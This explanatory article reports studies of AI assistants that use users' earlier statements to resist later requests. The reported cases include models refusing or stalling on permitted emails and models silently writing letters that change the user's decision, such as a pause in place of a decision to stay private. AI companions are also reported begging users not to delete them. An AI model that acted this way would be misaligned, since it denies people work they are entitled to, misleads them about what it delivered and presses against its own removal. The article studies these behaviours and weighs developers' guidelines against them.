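For the first study, Yang searched Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu for first-hand accounts of assistants that resisted their users or brought up earlier conversations. The English searches returned 7,786 results, of which Yang kept 109. Nine Chinese reports brought the total to 118.

In one of the Chinese reports, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the pictures the user had already tried that day, including a portrait, a surfing scene and pixel art. After pointing out that the user had announced several final attempts before, it told them they were procrastinating and refused to help further.

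In a happier case, a programmer starting a project told an assistant not to produce complete code because they wanted to learn the architecture themselves. When they later asked for a complete class (a self-contained unit of a program), the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted.

Both assistants used a person's earlier words as grounds for refusing a request. The programmer had given a standing instruction, whereas the person making pictures had only said what they expected to do next. That person's assistant may have been right about the procrastination, but nobody had asked it to prevent any. The programmer's instruction seems to have had no expiry date and no way to override it, so the same refusal might have been much less welcome on the day of a deadline.

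Some of the other reports have more than one possible explanation. AI companions begged users not to delete them, and one user put off a planned deletion as a result. The shared history could explain the begging, but so could the company's interest in keeping customers. In another report, an assistant refused an engineering student's question about aerospace components when the student was signed in, then answered it in detail when they were signed out. The stored history might have caused the refusal, or the assistant might have answered differently the second time by chance.

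The reports can't show how common any of this is, because Yang searched for problems and people rarely post about an assistant that wrote the email they asked for.

### An email about Alex

In the second study, each model advised a simulated executive who had removed a senior technical employee called Alex in a reorganisation four months earlier. They discussed the consequences for ten rounds. In one version the executive kept insisting that the decision was right, in another had doubts but tended to return to that view, and in a third came to regret the decision.

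The executive then asked for something that contradicted the conversation. After the first two versions, the executive asked for an email offering Alex full reinstatement. After the third, the executive asked for an announcement that the company would recruit from outside, which ruled out Alex's return. Yang ran each version 15 times with each of the six models, for a total of 270 runs.

The models behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the requested text in only 4 of its 45 runs, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. To check whether the models simply disliked the requests, Yang gave five of them the same requests with no earlier conversation, and they complied all 130 times. (Yang no longer had access to the sixth, Gemini, which had complied in 44 of its 45 runs anyway.)

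Something in the conversations therefore caused the resistance, but the change of mind may not have been the only cause. Without the conversation, a model had no information about Alex and little to object to. The conversation supplied arguments against the new decision, some of which the model had helped to make, so it may partly have been defending its own advice. Claude resisted changes of mind in either direction. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, two Chinese models, mostly resisted bringing Alex back, which suggests that their resistance also reflected a judgment about the decision itself.

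In 73 runs the executive got no usable text. The models refused outright in 24 and stalled in the other 49, questioning the decision or asking what had changed while they held the text back. Claude nearly always stalled, and Kimi nearly always refused. Two AI judges agreed that 44 of the 49 stalling replies cited the user's earlier statements or commitments. If Dana's assistant behaved like this, it would quote her March sentence and promise her the email once she had explained herself. Lang's rules for co-reasoning would allow the assistant to ask what had changed, but not to withhold the email until she answered.

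Earlier doubts didn't clearly make it easier for the executive to change course. Kimi wrote the reinstatement email in 8 of 15 runs when the executive had been sure of the original decision, and in 4 of 15 when the executive had wavered. Yang suggests that wavering made the new decision look unstable. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance. The possibility that it's real is worrying, though, because someone who thinks aloud about a decision would then have more trouble getting help to act on it.

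After each request, the executive asked whether they should hear anything else before acting. This time, 268 of the 270 replies gave a view based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 had already written every text, and it gave a view every time. An assistant can evidently remember what someone said, disagree with their new decision and still do what they ask.

### Letters that changed the decision

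Of the 197 texts the models delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, most of them apologies or conciliatory phrases. DeepSeek V4-Pro altered 28 of its 29 reinstatement emails but only 1 of its 15 announcements. An apology is fairly normal when offering someone their job back, so some of these changes may have had little to do with the executive's earlier views. They could still matter, since an employer may have legal reasons not to admit fault.

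A second scenario produced more serious changes. Over ten turns, each model helped a founder work through concerns about taking a company public. The founder then concluded that the company should stay private and asked for an email telling the board. The models wrote that email in only 9 of 90 replies. They withheld it in 45, and in 36 they wrote one that told the board something else, for example that the company was pausing its plans and would return to them later.

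| Model | Texts about Alex delivered | Delivered texts with unrequested changes | Email to the board: as decided | Email to the board: decision altered | Email to the board: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
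| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

The founder had only just reached the decision, so a careful human adviser might also have asked "Are you sure?" before drafting something for the board. That could excuse withholding some of the emails, but not writing one that announces a pause when the founder has decided to stop.

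The board scenario also shows that one good result guarantees little. OpenAI's model had the best record on Alex, but the slightly older GPT-5.4 never wrote the email the founder wanted. A test that only checked whether an email appeared would have passed it 13 times out of 15.

Newer models have replaced all of these and may score quite differently. Yang's users also never said why they had changed their minds. A model that stalls when the executive only asks for the email might write it at once if the executive mentioned that Alex's replacement had resigned.

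### What people sent

The third study tested how people respond to an assistant that behaves in these ways. Yang recruited 360 American adults who had used AI chat tools. In the scenario, each managed a $10,000 investment in a startup. They ranked their best reasons for supporting it, worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to six other potential investors, and sent the letter.

The scenario then jumped forward sixteen days. The lead investor had withdrawn $6,000, and all 360 participants chose to withdraw completely. They signed a statement giving a reason and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's reply depended on which of six groups they were in. Yang's team had written all the replies in advance, so everyone in a group saw the same behaviour.

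| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation letter | Sent the assistant's version | Sent nothing | Finally preferred to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | – | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's own top reason for investing | 46.8% | – | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Questioned the decision without citing anything specific | 55.0% | – | 45.0% | 56.7% |
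| Asked whether the person wanted to hear its view first | 60.7% | – | 39.3% | 57.4% |
| Openly resisted, citing what they had done together | 59.6% | – | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Silently wrote a letter suspending the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

The four groups in the middle of the table got no letter at first, but they could have one immediately by repeating the request. Even so, far fewer of them sent one. All the letters they did send cancelled the investment, as they had asked. With silent substitution, almost as many people sent a letter as when the assistant complied, but most of those letters didn't match the request.

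Yang excluded another 125 people who took part while the survey platform was having problems, because many of them had finished suspiciously fast. Including them barely changes the results.

Some of the people who sent nothing may have reconsidered and been glad of the chance, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the assistant did harm. The experiment ended too soon to find out. It does show that even a polite question can make people less likely to send the letter. When the assistant asked permission to give its view, 24 of 61 people declined to hear it, yet about the same share of the group sent the letter as when the assistant openly resisted. Yang concludes that assistants should keep such pauses for decisions with enough at stake.

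Whenever the assistant mentioned or questioned something, it also held the letter back, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the remark from the effect of the delay. A sentence above Dana's finished email might have as large an effect on her decision as the experiment measured, or a much smaller one.

### Why quoting the past made no clear difference

A challenge that cited the participant's own reason reduced sending by 8.2 percentage points more than one that didn't. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 25.0 points to an increase of 9.3, so citing the reason may have reduced sending substantially, had no effect, or increased it somewhat. With about 60 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only differences of about 25 points or more.

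If the true effect was small, the timing could explain it. The 16 days passed only in the story. Participants had ranked their reasons and sent the first letter earlier in a session that typically took 16 minutes, so asking "Are you sure?" would probably have brought those reasons to mind without a quotation. Dana, by contrast, may have forgotten what she said six months ago, and a quotation could remind her of it when a general question wouldn't.

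Alternatively, the interruption itself may explain most of the effect. People in all four of these groups had to ask again if they wanted to go ahead, and some may have found it easier to leave things as they were. The results from the group that met open resistance fit this explanation, because the assistant also cited its shared history with those people, yet they sent slightly more letters than the group whose challenge cited nothing specific.

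The result doesn't quite fit the theory that quotations work mainly through dissonance, but a difference of 8 points is too uncertain to count against it, and the study didn't measure discomfort. The participants had publicly recommended the investment, and the assistant then confronted some of them with their own best argument for it, which should have made them uncomfortable.

### Why so many people went back on their decision

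When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter without trying to persuade people either way, 26 of 60 said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. In this group, 53 people had sent the letter but only 34 preferred to cancel at the end, so at least 19 sent it and then said they would rather suspend.

Yang gives no cause for this, but the scenario suggests a few. All 360 participants chose full withdrawal, which would be surprising if the decision had been completely open, so some may have been following the story more than making up their minds. They had also spent the first part of the session arguing for the startup and may have kept some sympathy for it. And about 80% had signed a statement that their funding priorities had changed, which is as much a reason to wait for more money as to leave for good.

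So the assistant shouldn't get the blame or credit for everyone who ended up preferring to suspend. When it substituted its own letter, 42 of 60 people ended up with that preference, 16 more than when it complied. The challenge that cited people's reasons also produced significantly more reversals than compliance did.

The people Yang studied had much weaker ties to their decisions than Dana has to hers. They had no money at stake, had never met the startup's founders, and could only approve the letter, ask for changes or hold it. Someone emailing a real client might read more carefully, or might skim because it is the tenth email of the day. The experiment also used a single scenario and a conversation that lasted a few minutes, so it can't show what happens after an assistant has collected notes about someone for a year.

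### Open challenge and silent substitution

The people who got the substituted letter could read all of it in the chat, but nothing marked it as different from what they had asked for, and only 7 of the 60 sent a cancellation. To get a cancellation letter, they had to point out that the letter should say they were leaving. If they only asked for a different tone, the assistant reworded the letter but kept the suspension.

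Of the 45 people who sent the assistant's version, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. The other 11 said they wanted to cancel it, which contradicted the letter they had sent. Some of the 34 may have noticed the change and liked it, some may have preferred to suspend all along, and some may have adopted the letter's decision after sending it. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so we can't tell which explanation applies to whom.

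Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the assistant had tried to change their mind. The average was 2.37 when it substituted its own letter and 2.57 when it did what they asked, with no detectable difference between the two. The averages ranged from 3.90 to 4.60 when it challenged them openly or asked for permission. Substitution, the tactic that altered most people's actions, therefore felt like ordinary help. It is a clear example of hidden influence, even though the whole letter was on the screen.

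Dana can at least argue with an open challenge. Silent substitution removes that chance, and it would also mislead the company, whose records would show a finished task and a satisfied user.

The boundary isn't always obvious, because any assistant that drafts an email makes choices its user didn't specify. Yang recommends that the assistant disclose any material departure from the requested decision outside the draft and get explicit approval. For Dana, a reasonable test is whether the change would affect the client's understanding of whether she is taking the job, when she will start or what she will do. The assistant needn't mention a warmer greeting, but it should disclose writing "I could probably start on Monday" if she had agreed to start on Saturday. Disclosure matters even more when the assistant sends emails itself, because Dana may not see the text at all.

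### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers have written rules about this conflict. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which leaves room for other evidence, such as something Dana said in March.

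*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec passages that come closest to her case. Someone might regret sending an angry email, or realise on reflection that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". GPT, the Spec's name for the model, may raise such considerations when appropriate. But a model that privately decides what a person really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". GPT must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

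Under those rules, the assistant may tell Dana that she once wanted her weekends free, but it must not write as though she had already declined. Altering the emails to the board clearly breaks the rules. Stalling is harder to judge. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection, and a model that held back the email about Alex could be described as doing this. The quoted passages don't specify whether the model should ask before or after it provides the email, although that order may have mattered most in Yang's experiment.

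Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers nearly everyone would accept, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. The angry email is one of these, since most people have regretted sending one and waiting an hour usually does no harm. Dana's case is harder because her email is polite, the client is waiting, and she may not regret sending it.

Other new rules cover memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences a model has inferred from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level of authority. The model also has to distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. If the assistant had only inferred from Dana's late-night messages that she was overworked, it could not block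 her email on that basis.

The Spec does tell models to ask before some actions. In one of its examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the bank details on a bill have changed. Most users would want that question because new bank details can be a sign of fraud, whereas a change of mind about weekend work isn't a sign that anything has gone wrong.

KIberblick also reports that GPT should give full and correct answers to questions about how it used context. This would help Dana if she suspected something, but it would have done little for Yang's participants, most of whom didn't seem to notice anything to ask about.

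OpenAI also explained, in an earlier account of the Spec, that it gives instructions so much weight because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it said, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that trained an assistant to hold people to their former wishes would be doing something similar on a smaller scale, because it would be deciding for all its users which of their wishes counted.

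Anthropic's guidance for Claude relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the model both to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term wellbeing. Under this guidance, it matters whether people who depend on Claude for something would endorse doing so on reflection. The constitution mentions that some people who ask for code want to learn to write it and others just want the code. The programmer in Yang's first study wanted to learn and had told the assistant so.

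Dana is entitled to decide whether she works one weekend, so concern for her wellbeing could justify a remark but hardly a delay. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not show that restraint with the executive or the founder, and withheld nearly every text from them. But it never sent the board a different decision from the founder's, which fits the constitution's requirement that Claude be open about declining and not present a watered-down result as what was asked for. GPT-5.4 had the opposite fault, usually writing an email but usually changing the decision in it.

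Anthropic says that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The GPT models Yang tested came out before the October revision, so their results can't show whether the new rules work. To find out, someone would have to repeat the tests on current models and read the emails the models write as well as count them.
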